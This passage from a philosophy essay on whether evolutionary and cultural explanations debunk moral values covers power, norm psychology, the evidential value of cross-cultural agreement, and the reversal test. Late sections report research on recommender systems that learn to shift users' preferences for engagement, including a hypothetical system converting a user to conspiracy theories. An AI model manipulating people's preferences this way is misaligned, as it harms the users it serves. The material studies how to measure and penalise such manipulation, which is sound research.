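People sometimes follow a norm because someone forces them to. William Durham objected in 1991 that the standard models of cultural evolution treat people as free to choose what they adopt. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin later argued similarly that a ruler can impose a belief or practice on a whole population by decree. Cofnas accepts this objection for moral norms but not for culture in general, because he thinks coalitions deliberately imposed moral norms on early human bands.

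Religion shows how much institutions can matter. The Kwaio people of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, traditionally believe in watchful ancestral spirits. Morin reports an estimate that such beliefs have lasted there for at least two thousand years in small, scattered mountain settlements, where they probably had to be intuitive to survive. Most of the islanders are now Christians, although the doctrine that God is both three and one is hard to grasp. Missionaries have authority, standard texts and institutions, so not every part of their teaching has to be intuitive.

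If coalitions or institutions decide which norms prevail, the biases of ordinary people matter less. But the people who make the rules have human minds too, and may impose norms that feel natural to them. A debunker could therefore ask whether the rule-makers' preferences had anything to do with moral truth.

A moral realist could use the same history to defend our moral intuitions. Unlike natural selection, a coalition can choose a rule because its members think it is right. Cofnas considers whether early humans used reason to discover moral truths and then enforced them. Over many generations, this enforcement could have favored people whose instincts agreed with the rules, which would have made our moral intuitions reliable. He rejects this account, but it shows that we cannot tell whether a norm tracked the truth just from knowing that it originated in power.

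The evidence about these early coalitions is indirect, since nobody can observe how bands made rules in the Middle Paleolithic. The importance of power is much easier to establish for recent norms, because we can often find out who imposed them and what happened when those people lost control.

### Whether norm psychology is learned

Dale's model includes an inherited capacity to learn norms, which he regards as less controversial than the biases. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) challenges the idea that we inherit any mental mechanisms specialized for norms.

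In 2006, Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed the view she rejects, that people are born with one mechanism that detects and learns the norms around them and another that stores the norms and motivates people to obey them and punish violators. In support, they and later researchers point out that norms exist in every society and that children respond to them early. Three-year-olds, for example, protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult. Adults also follow norms when they have nothing to gain, such as when they tip in a restaurant they will never visit again. In experiments, people pay to punish strangers who cheat other strangers.

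Heyes proposes that we inherit only general processes, which serve many functions in many species. Children then build the specialized processes, including explicit thinking about rules, from reasoning and their understanding of other minds as they interact with other people. She calls a specialized mental process acquired this way a "cognitive gadget". She argues that her account fits the evidence better than the view that the specialized processes are inherited, but her stated aim is to give researchers a way to test the two against each other.

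If Heyes is right, Dale's model has to drop the claim that people inherit a capacity for norms. It may keep its biases, since disgust and affection could influence what people learn even if they acquire that capacity from their culture. A debunker who relies on cultural attraction can accept this, because a value can fit a mind that culture helped to form. But the debunker has to explain how people acquired that part of their psychology. If parents and teachers taught a child to think about rules by giving her reasons and answering her objections, a value's fit with her mind may partly reflect those reasons.

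### Separating the causes

The debunker's causal premise is best supported for norms like the purity rule, which have a plausible mechanism and a historical test of something similar. A bias plausibly favors family loyalty, but there is no convincing account of how a parent's affection becomes a rule for everyone. The premise is weakest for positions that have gained support through argument, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, because what looks like bias may be a response to reasons. None of this evidence gives a percentage for how much bias explains about values in general. The figures for changing opinions describe differences between issues, not how much of anyone's belief comes from bias.

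Better data could separate four possible causes, which lead to different expectations.

| Main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Bias | Separate groups move toward the same version of the norm, even if nobody enforces it, benefits from it or argues for it |
| Power | The norm changes when rulers change, and weakens when enforcement stops |
| Payoff | People copy neighbors who do well by following the norm, and drop it when it stops paying |
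| Argument | Opinion moves after people hear good arguments, and moves back if they learn that the arguments rest on false claims |

Researchers could extend the etiquette study by having coders also judge whether each of Erasmus's rules protected health, marked social class or had the support of schools. If disgust still predicted survival among rules that were otherwise alike, the health explanation would be less plausible. Rules about acts that were disgusting but harmless, or dangerous but not disgusting, would be especially useful. To answer Elias, the coders could use sixteenth-century descriptions of what people found disgusting, so that modern manners did not influence their judgments.

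Experiments could separate causes that are mixed together in history. Suppose researchers invent two equally strict rules, one against eating with people who have touched a corpse and one against eating with people who have touched a certain kind of pebble. They ask people to pass the rules along chains of retelling. In some chains a respected leader endorses the pebble rule, in others people earn money by following it, and in others they hear an argument that the pebbles are poisonous and later learn that they are not. If the corpse rule lasts longer when neither rule has any such support, disgust probably gives it an advantage. The amount of authority, money or argument it takes for the pebble rule to last as long would then be a rough measure of that advantage.

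## What agreement across societies is evidence of

Nobody has run experiments like these on most values, so people who want to know why a value is common often look at how many societies hold it. Separate people or societies may converge on the same value because they recognize that it is correct, because they would all endorse it on reflection, or because they share a bias. We can't tell which from agreement alone, but agreement can be evidence for one of these explanations if we know something about the bias and about how the societies came to agree.

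### Ten societies with a shared bias

The following example is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Ten societies each decide whether to adopt a value. They judge independently, and each has some ability to judge well. A society adopts the value with a probability of 0.8 if the value is sound and 0.4 if it is not. For now, "sound" means correct independently of anyone's attitudes. If all ten societies adopt the value, we should multiply the odds that it is sound by

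(0.8 / 0.4)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Someone who had given the value a 30 percent chance of being sound should now be more than 99 percent confident.

Suppose instead that people in all ten societies share a bias that makes a society adopt the value 70 percent of the time, regardless of its merits. The other 30 percent of the time, the society judges as before. It then adopts a sound value with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and an unsound one with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. Unanimous adoption now multiplies the odds that the value is sound by only about 3.9, which would raise a 30 percent probability to about 63 percent.

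A bias can also work against a value. If the bias makes a society reject the value 70 percent of the time, the probabilities of adoption fall to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The first is still twice the second, so unanimous adoption again multiplies the odds by 1,024.

| Shared bias | Chance of adoption if sound | Chance of adoption if unsound | Effect of unanimous adoption on the odds |
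|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | × 1,024 |
| Forces adoption 70 percent of the time | 0.94 | 0.82 | × 3.9 |
| Forces rejection 70 percent of the time | 0.24 | 0.12 | × 1,024 |

Agreement on a value is therefore much weaker evidence that the value is sound when a bias favors it, but not when a bias opposes it. A bias toward a value adds many adoptions that would have happened whether or not the value was sound. A bias against it removes adoptions of sound and unsound values in the same proportion, so each remaining adoption is as strong evidence as before. The chance that all ten societies adopt a value against the bias is less than one in a million, even if the value is sound, but partial agreement can also be informative. If six of the ten adopt a value that the bias opposes, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of about 36. If six adopt a value that the bias favors, the odds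 fall by about the same factor, because four societies resisted the bias. When a bias favors a value, we can often learn more from the societies that lack it than from those that have it.

These results depend on the societies judging the value independently. If one society judged it and the other nine copied it without thinking, the ten adoptions together would only double the odds, as a single adoption would. The example also assumes that the bias acts separately in each society. If it acted on either all ten or none, unanimous adoption would multiply the odds by only about 1.05.

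The bias must also be unrelated to whether the value is sound. Suppose it forced societies to adopt sound values 70 percent of the time but unsound ones only 35 percent of the time. Unanimous adoption would then multiply the odds that the value is sound by about 76 instead of 3.9. Sterelny and Fraser believe something like this about the feelings that support cooperation. Such a link can also make agreement useless as evidence. If a bias forced societies to reject sound values 85 percent of the time and unsound ones 70 percent of the time, the probability of adoption would be 0.12 in both cases, so unanimous adoption despite the bias would not be evidence that the value is sound.

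A global debunker such as Street would object to the example's assumption that societies have some ability to detect independent truths about value. Without that ability, they are just as likely to adopt an unsound value as a sound one, and no amount of agreement changes the odds. The calculation is therefore useful only to someone who already thinks people have some insight into value, unless the agreement we find is hard to explain without such insight.

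### Agreement as evidence of endorsement

We could instead use "sound" to mean that people would keep the value after reflection. The arithmetic stays the same, but the plausibility of its assumptions changes. It is easier to believe that societies have some ability to judge whether a value is sound in this sense, because people who have thought about it a little have some evidence about whether they would keep it if they thought more. A constructivist also doesn't have to explain how anyone detected an independent truth.

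If a sound value is one people would endorse on reflection, it is harder to believe that the bias is unrelated to soundness, because people reflect with the same minds that spread the value. If family loyalty is easy to feel, this helps it spread and probably helps it survive reflection. The better comparison is then the case where agreement multiplied the odds by 76. So agreement that follows a bias can be much better evidence that people would endorse a value on reflection than that the value is correct independently of them.

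This depends on the bias. If disgust helps purity rules spread but doesn't help them survive reflection, agreement about them is weak evidence in this sense too.

Power can also produce agreement without endorsement. Cofnas thinks a society's norms depend largely on which faction has the most power. If that is right, and similar factions win in ten societies, all ten may have a norm that most of their members would drop if they safely could. But if people in many societies kept a value that was hard to feel and that their rulers punished, this would be strong evidence that they endorsed it.

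### Cooperative values in 60 societies

Some philosophers and anthropologists doubt that there are any universal moral values. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse 2019) tested a theory that predicts at least seven. On this theory, morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that people regularly face. The researchers used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They predicted that people in every society would consider these behaviors good.

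The study used an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed descriptions of societies they have studied. Its sample consisted of 60 societies from six regions of the world. The sample's designers had chosen these societies to reduce Galton's problem, which is that societies may not be independent cases. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one professional ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year.

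Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. After resolving their disagreements, the three had 962 observations, 961 of which presented the behavior as good. The exception came from the Chuuk, who could admire open stealing because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

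Despite the near-perfect score, the researchers found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, so the ethnographies provided no evidence either way for more than a third of the possible combinations of society and value. They found fairness in dividing resources least often. The coders often disagreed at first, especially about fairness, because the third coder counted sharing of any kind. But they never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval, so different coding decisions would probably not have reversed the result. A more serious worry is that a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Some of the 961 observations may therefore reflect the ethnographers' vocabulary more than the views of the people they described.

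The agreement is also very general. Under the instructions, not stealing "from your group at least" counted as respect for property, so a society that raided its neighbors could qualify. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, nine of which involved a choice between family and group. Two societies could value both family and group and still disagree about whether a man should report his brother for theft. Most arguments about family loyalty are about how much it should weigh against other values, and the study did not measure that.

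The researchers sampled distant societies, which are less likely to have copied one another. But distance can't remove a bias that all humans share, and according to the study's theory, natural selection gave people everywhere dispositions to cooperate. For someone who thinks that values are correct independently of our attitudes, the agreement therefore resembles the case in which unanimity multiplied the odds by 3.9. The agreement is stronger evidence if Sterelny and Fraser are right that moral truths are about cooperation. The theory doesn't connect purity with any kind of cooperation, and the researchers didn't look for agreement about purity, so the study doesn't support the rule against eating with people who have handled a corpse.

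### Liberal values and the biases they oppose

Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that societies have been converging on liberalism for centuries, despite our biases against it, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognizes people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence.

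His evidence covers many issues. Murder in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery, which Aristotle and the Bible accepted, is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half of the world's countries were by the time he wrote. Most governments have given up judicial torture, women have gained the vote, and the British and French empires have collapsed.

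Huemer thinks debunkers can't explain the trend toward liberal values. Like Levy and Levy, he considers it much too fast for natural selection. Culture can change faster, but saying that people became liberal because their culture did doesn't explain why the culture changed. Economics might explain a single change, such as the end of slavery, which may have become less profitable as industry replaced farming. But if votes for women, the decline of torture and the end of empires each had a separate cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all fit one coherent moral outlook.

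In his own explanation, people can sometimes grasp moral truths through reason, as they grasp mathematical truths, though emotion, desire and upbringing often mislead them. Some people are a little less biased than their neighbors and notice some of their society's errors. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influential positions, so they gradually change people's minds. They rarely see far ahead. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers could go further more easily once people had accepted his view. Over centuries, such steps can turn terrible values into fairly good ones, even if genes and culture almost entirely determine what most people believe.

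Huemer claims that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would eventually condemn it and then abolish it. He doesn't claim that the injustice of slavery physically caused anything. Street would ask how people could detect moral truths that have no effects. Huemer answers that mathematical truths have no effects either, and we know many of them. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks mathematical knowledge has a better explanation, but it means that Huemer's opponents need an objection specific to morality.

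Huemer claims that liberal values look like rejections of bias, and the ten societies help show why this matters. We would expect evolution and culture to make people favor their own group and admire conquest, and the idea that all people are equal opposes both tendencies. If he is right, agreement on liberal values keeps its full weight as evidence, and he can accept a debunking explanation of illiberal values, which he thinks would strengthen his case. That explanation might also undermine family loyalty, because one of his examples of an apparently evolved bias is the idea that one's own children are more important than other people.

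### Self-interest, safety and empathy

Some biases may push people toward liberal values. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, begins with self-interest. Most people do not want to be bullied, robbed or killed, so when a majority gains power, it tends to adopt norms that protect its members.

Anthropologists have never recorded a group of nomadic foragers in which men accept direct orders from one another, and all such groups require people to share large game. If early humans lived the same way, liberal norms within a group are very old, although foragers were often extremely violent toward outsiders. Cofnas thinks farming interrupted these norms. Farming societies could support large populations and armies, which needed hierarchies, and these societies destroyed or absorbed their more equal neighbors. Hierarchy therefore spread through conquest, even if few people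 preferred it. On this account, the trend that impressed Huemer is partly a return to something people had wanted all along.

Self-interest also helps explain why the changes fit together. Slaves, women and colonized peoples all wanted others to stop mistreating them, so they made similar demands. One group's success could inspire another's. In 1780 an enslaved woman named Bett heard someone read aloud the new Massachusetts constitution's statement that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. The men who led the French Revolution proclaimed equality but refused it to women, and they executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of women's rights.

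Cofnas asks why such men, if they had recognized a moral truth, failed to see that it applied to others. Huemer could reply that reformers see only a little farther than their contemporaries, as Locke did. But the self-interest explanation predicts more specifically that each group will tend to stop pushing for rights once it has secured its own.

Some of the decline in violence may not involve a change in values. The American murder rate fell by about half from the 1990s to the late 2010s, and Cofnas thinks nobody would attribute this to a stronger belief that murder is wrong. Wars can also continue when nobody wants them. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but couldn't trust their enemies. A government strong enough to punish attackers can make it safe for both sides to stop fighting. Once violence becomes rare, people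 may become more sensitive to it and more able to empathize with others, though Cofnas acknowledges that this is hard to test directly.

Huemer anticipates the explanation that wealth and safety make people more liberal, and objects that the rich and secure aristocrats of the past were not liberal. *Testing Moral Progress*, a blog post arguing that wealth explains changing values better than moral learning does, gives examples that weaken this objection. For example, rich societies have much lower fertility than poor ones, even when rich people within a society have about as many children as everyone else. Similarly, living in a rich society might make people more liberal even if being richer than their neighbors does not.

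Self-interest can't explain why people with power sometimes help those without it, so Cofnas also appeals to empathy. Harriet Beecher Stowe said she wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved people, and many of her readers turned against slavery. A realist could say that empathy is how we perceive that slavery is wrong. Cofnas replies that we can explain why empathy evolved without mentioning moral truth.

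The argument about convergence now leads back to Street's dilemma. Cofnas seems right to conclude that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor antirealism. If self-interest and empathy push people toward liberalism, their agreement on much of it reflects a shared bias. But a realist who thinks moral truths are whatever enlightened self-interest requires could accept the whole history as an account of how people discovered those truths.

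The same history is better evidence of what people would endorse. If majorities in very different societies choose protection from abuse whenever they have the power to, they would probably endorse that protection on reflection too. It is less clear that they would endorse extending it to people who can't demand it.

### How many independent judgments there were

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the many cases Huemer counts, which cover war, slavery, torture, racism and women's rights in country after country, are not independent. Slavery was often a racist practice, so people who opposed one had reason to oppose the other. Movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights. Countries also influenced one another, by example, by negotiation and sometimes by force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance,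 came out of negotiations at the United Nations after the Second World War.

In the example, ten societies that followed two leaders would provide two judgments, and their agreement would multiply the odds by 4 instead of 1,024. But agreement reached through influence can still count as evidence. Astronomers in Japan and Egypt did not have to discover the age of the earth independently for their agreement to count, because they could check the evidence and reject a wrong estimate. A country that borrows a value after examining it provides more evidence than one that adopts it to please an ally. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes a similar point against the philosopher Michael Smith, who took past agreement as a sign that moral argument leads people toward the truth. Agreement can have causes other than good reasoning, so a realist also has to show that people agreed for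 the right reasons.

Societies can also converge without copying if the same conditions affect them all. Hopster suggests that industry and global trade gave many countries similar problems, such as how to cooperate with people of other ethnicities, and that similar norms helped solve them. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* provides some evidence for an effect of trade. In the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups, universalist values and trust were more prominent among groups that had money and traded with other communities. Enke regards the evidence that markets caused this as tentative. If they did, many societies could have become more concerned with strangers without borrowing the idea or discovering that it was true.

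Hopster thinks the abolition of slavery fits antirealism better than realism. People had argued against slavery long before the abolitionists succeeded, and he cites work by Nigel Pleasants suggesting that abolition succeeded only once wage labor offered a practical alternative. If people abolished slavery because they recognized its injustice, it is puzzling that the earlier arguments achieved so little. Huemer can answer that people who depended on slavery had a strong motive not to see that it was wrong, and that wage labor weakened this motive. This answer is consistent with his view that interests distort moral judgment, but it attributes the timing of abolition to economic change, which leaves less for moral insight to explain.

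Hopster accepts that reasoning contributed to the trend, but he thinks people were trying to be consistent rather than perceiving independent truths. He admits that consistency doesn't determine which judgment should change, since the villagers could also become consistent by refusing to eat with butchers too. Someone who respects only members of the tribe can extend that respect to outsiders only by also judging that the difference is morally irrelevant. Hopster attributes the direction of change partly to lessons from history and to the inclusion of people whom earlier discussions had left out. These causes are plausible, but a realist could reply that listening to more people is also a good way to discover one's errors.

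Hopster's conclusion that history supports antirealism over Huemer's realism goes further than his evidence. He gives good reasons to think we can explain the trend without independent moral truths, but whether that counts against such truths is part of the older dispute about parsimony. He also grants that the trend is less robust than Huemer suggests, and that it looks stronger partly because of the examples people choose and their Western perspective. *Testing Moral Progress* points out that a shift in values need not be convergence. If every society became more liberal by the same amount, they would disagree as much as before.

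Agreement that we should treat foreigners as equals would be especially good evidence, because it would go against both self-interest and loyalty to one's own group. But there is little such agreement. Cofnas knows of no mainstream politician who wants to distribute a country's resources worldwide according to need. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 percent thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6 percent thought it spent too little, although aid was less than 1 percent of the federal budget. Concern for animals may be a better case for the realist, because it has grown in much of the world. Animals can't demand their own rights, so self-interest doesn't explain this concern well, though empathy might.

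## Whether a debunked value can still serve as the default

Suppose that agreement across societies is no evidence for family loyalty. This doesn't help a reformer who wants parents to treat all children alike, since undercutting the evidence for one value doesn't support its rivals. Parents still have to raise their children while the argument goes on, so a defender of family loyalty can propose it as the default.

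But a lack of evidence on both sides is no more a reason to keep a value than to replace it. The defender needs some other ground, of which there are at least four: people have made plans that depend on the value, changing it would be disruptive, it is stable, and nobody steered people toward it. Any of these might support a value merely because it is entrenched. To find out whether fit with the mind adds anything, we can compare family loyalty with a hypothetical rule, imposed by a king centuries ago, that people must leave a tenth of their property to the temple. Officials have always enforced this rule, and people would soon forget it if the officials stopped.

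### Expectations, costs, stability and steering

A woman may have spent her savings on her children's education because she expected them to care for her in old age. If her children decided at forty that they owed her no more than they owe anyone else, she would have good reason to complain. But priests who borrowed money to repair the temple because they expected the bequests to continue would have much the same complaint. Expectations depend on how reliably people have followed a value, whatever made them follow it. Only people who have relied on the value have this complaint, so a reformer could respect their expectations by changing the rule only for the next generation.

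Giving up either value would take some one-time effort, such as rewriting the law of inheritance. Giving up family loyalty would also take continual effort. In the invented chain of retellings, where the mind pulls people toward 7, a society that wanted to hold family loyalty at 3 would have to offset a pull of 0.2 × (7 − 3) = 0.8 points at every retelling, perhaps through constant teaching. Suppose a reform takes 10 units of effort to introduce and brings benefits worth 3 units a year. The benefits make up for the initial effort in a little over three years. If people also have to spend 2 units a year resisting the pull, this takes ten years, and if they have to spend 3, it never happens.

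This effort has to be repeated because the existing value fits the human mind. Nobody would have to keep reminding people not to leave money to the temple, a practice that lacks this fit. But like other limits that human nature sets on reform, the need for repeated effort doesn't show that the existing value is better, and it also makes hostility to outsiders hard to remove.

A value that fits the mind is also stable, because people tend to return to it after a war or a failed experiment. That stability lets strangers predict one another's behavior, which helps them cooperate. But it also weakens the case for protecting the value. If a society tried the reformer's proposal and regretted it, family loyalty would probably come back without much help. Concern for distant strangers is harder to feel, and a society that lost it might need centuries to rebuild it. If we are cautious because some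 losses are hard to reverse, we should be more careful with values that don't fit the mind than with values that do.

The clearest point in favor of family loyalty seems to be that nobody steered its spread. The king's subjects can complain that he shaped their values to suit himself, but nobody can make that complaint about family loyalty if it spread only because people found it easy to feel. This removes an objection but doesn't give a reason to keep family loyalty as the default, just as the fact that nobody steers an epidemic is no reason to let it run its course.

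These grounds can make a debunked value the default, but only a weak one. A villager who washes the dead has to eat alone until she pays the priests to cleanse her. Because the purity rule has no evidence in its favor, her complaint has to outweigh only the trouble of changing the rule.

### The reversal test

People may also prefer their values simply because they already hold them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this kind of error status quo bias. They cite a survey in which two groups of California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent chose their own service and 5.8 percent chose the first group's.

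Bostrom and Ord propose a test to detect the bias. When people think that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences, we ask them whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present amount is better than the amounts on either side of it. Few possible amounts can have this property, so it would be surprising if the present one did. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose making humans more intelligent but would not want them less intelligent.

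Someone might think that family loyalty is best at a strength of 7, the level toward which people drift. She may say that children would suffer at 6 and that officials would give jobs to their cousins at 8. Those are reasons for wanting more or less loyalty, but she still has to explain why they balance exactly at the level people find easiest to feel.

One explanation Bostrom and Ord consider is that evolution has already found the best amount of a trait. They accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not in general. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce but harms them now. Natural selection also favors leaving descendants rather than living well. Someone who has accepted the debunking argument's epistemic premise is even less able to rely on this explanation.

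She could instead appeal to the burdens of transition. The United States may have good reason to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord reply that people often exaggerate such burdens, which they bear once, while the benefits of an improvement last. This reply is weaker for cognitively favored values, because the burden of holding people away from 7 recurs. Institutions can also make a present level worth keeping. Bostrom and Ord see no net benefit in making everyone four inches taller, since clothes and buildings suit people of the present height. Pensions and inheritance law may suit the present strength of family loyalty in the same way, but people could have designed them to suit a different strength.

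Another reply appeals to risk. People know roughly what life is like when family loyalty is at 7, and much less about life at 3. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone does not favor leaving things as they are, because a change may also turn out better than expected. It favors the present only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains, which is hard to show for a small change that people can undo. But the reformer proposes a large change, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive there, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. The test also covers only consequences, so it doesn't settle whether parents have duties to their children that no good result could override.

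Someone who prefers the values we drift toward may not be attached to the values we have now. Bostrom and Ord distinguish two meanings of "the status quo", the present amount of something and whatever will result if nobody intervenes. They imagine that a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence and that a permanent gene therapy makes up the loss. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless they add more poison to the water. Hardly anyone would add it, and Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

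The two meanings also have different implications when values drift. Suppose that family loyalty in some community is at 4 and rising toward 7. A person attached to the present level would try to stop the rise, while a person attached to drift would let it happen. Now suppose that the human mind favored 3 instead. If the second person would then prefer 3, she values the absence of interference and doesn't think that any level is best.

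But we can also apply the reversal test to interference. Michael Sandel objected to genetic enhancement partly because it would give parents more control over what their children are like. Bostrom and Ord note that he seems to want parents to have less control than they have now, so his view may pass the test. The defender of drift has to say whether parents, teachers and novelists should do less to shape other people's values than they do now. If she wants them to do neither more nor less, she has to explain why the present amount is right.

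### Whether drift is neutral

A defender of drift must distinguish interference from what would have happened anyway. This is difficult because factors of attraction include schools, broadcasters and rulers as well as features of the mind. Suppose we add a school and a broadcaster to the invented chain. At each retelling, the school moves the expected strength of family loyalty 10 percent of the way toward 10, the broadcaster moves it 10 percent of the way toward 1, and the mind still moves it 20 percent of the way toward 7.

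| Influences at work | Strength at which the chain settles |
|---|---|
| Mind only | 7.0 |
| Mind and school | 8.0 |
| Mind and broadcaster | 5.0 |
| Mind, school and broadcaster | 6.25 |

People may think of 8 as the natural level if the school was there first, or 5 if the broadcaster was, and accuse whichever came later of interfering. Such a standard protects whoever began influencing people earlier. If the standard in the village is what would happen without the reformer, it includes whatever the priests do to keep the purity rule strict.

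Nobody grows up without institutions, and if Heyes is right about how children learn to think about norms, part of the mind's pull comes from those institutions. Counting only the mind's pull, which would make 7 the natural level, would then still include some of their influence. Even a pull that came entirely from inherited psychology would be neutral only in the sense that nobody chose it.

A baseline that isn't neutral can still be useful. We can measure how much the broadcaster has changed the level by comparing 6.25 with 8, where the chain would settle with the school but no broadcaster. But this comparison doesn't show whether the change was for the worse.

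### Natural preference shifts in recommender systems

Some computer scientists have proposed using such a baseline in practice. A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show people. If its designers train it to keep people engaged over a long period, it may learn to shift their preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed penalizing a system for doing this, so they needed a baseline to compare the changes with.

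Ideally, they would have used as their comparison how a person's preferences would change if she could see and take in all the available content. Since nobody can do that, they used a person who sees a random selection instead, and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They treated large departures from these shifts as a warning, without claiming that the shifts themselves were good, and accepted that this would sometimes penalize harmless changes. Natural shifts therefore have something close to default authority in their proposal.

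They tested the idea on simulated users. For each system, they scored how well the items that users chose suited three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed from random recommendations. These are the scores when the researchers gave the systems full access to the simulated users:

| System trained for long-term engagement | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
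|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized system scored highest on users' current preferences because it had moved those preferences toward what it could easily supply. The penalty reduced that score by about 30 percent, but users ended up with items that also suited their earlier preferences and the ones they would otherwise have developed. Real people may respond differently, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing preferences would benefit the system.

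The random selection influenced the simulated users too. Their preferences drifted in the opposite direction from their drift under the engagement-seeking systems, because the researchers had designed each user to move toward preferences that the user expected the available content to satisfy. A random selection also reflects what people have chosen to produce. If most videos praise family loyalty, most of a random sample will too.

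In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define natural change more generally, as whatever would happen if an AI system always did nothing. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would rate being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing some makes him a believer, and he then rates each further showing at 100. Over two rounds, the ratings total 0 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and 20 if it leaves him alone. Over three rounds the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him. Most people would say it should respect the preferences he had before.

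In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch when an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give her the same ratings as Bob, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana. If they are right, we have to judge the worth of exercise and conspiracy theories before we can decide whether to defer to natural change.

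Carroll and colleagues also consider judging a system by the preferences people would have developed naturally. They object that this gives up on helping people improve on their natural development and can still lead the system to influence them in undesirable ways. If the system must leave preferences exactly as they would have been, it can only do nothing in most of their examples. They propose a more flexible rule, under which a system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever preferences they could come to have. In the cases of Bob and Diana, this rule also permits only inaction.

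Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to the changing preferences of a whole society. Under the rule, a slaveholding society could not abolish slavery as long as its existing values opposed abolition. They recognize the danger of privileging inaction and conclude that the alternative is to make difficult judgments about which influences are acceptable. They also report that researchers who study whether social media amplifies some content disagree about the right baseline. Some compare a platform's selection with posts in chronological order, and others with random posts, another recommender or no platform at all.

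In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would limit how far and how fast a system may move people away from a baseline, but let the baseline depend on the context. For a teaching system, the right baseline might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence.

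This seems right, but someone then has to decide which preferences reflect harm, a judgment that a neutral baseline was supposed to make unnecessary. Kanwal and Tran accept that their approach needs such judgments and want designers to state them openly. They propose other safeguards, including that people should endorse the outcome afterwards and that a system should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. The first would not protect Bob, since he would endorse the outcome once he believed the conspiracy theories, but the second would. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise separates legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral preferences, and argues that AI designers need to understand what produced a change. Whether people thought about the information in front of them may matter more than whether the change would have happened anyway.

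### Human biases in language models

A defender of drift probably can't recognize unsteered values by their fit with the mind, because machines may also help spread values that are easy to feel and remember. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, retell stories in chains, as psychologists have long asked people to do. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that models show many of the same biases as people, who tend to preserve negative, social and stereotypical information. The review takes this as a sign that the biases also operate outside the laboratory, because the models learn from text that people wrote.

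Other experiments suggest the resemblance is less close. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that the emotions in a story stayed stable across retellings, and suggests that people and ChatGPT may keep negative details while adding new material that balances them. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites work in which models strongly favored factual information, a bias people don't share. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between comparable items and found that they chose those described by a language model more often than people did. Developers have since replaced the models in the earlier experiments, and newer ones may have different biases.

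If a model shares a human bias, it will tend to change a story or a rule in the same direction as people would. A value that fits the human mind may therefore still have been spread partly by machines. If the biases differ, models could spread a value that people would have let fade. Showing people a random selection of posts would not remove either influence if models had written many of them.
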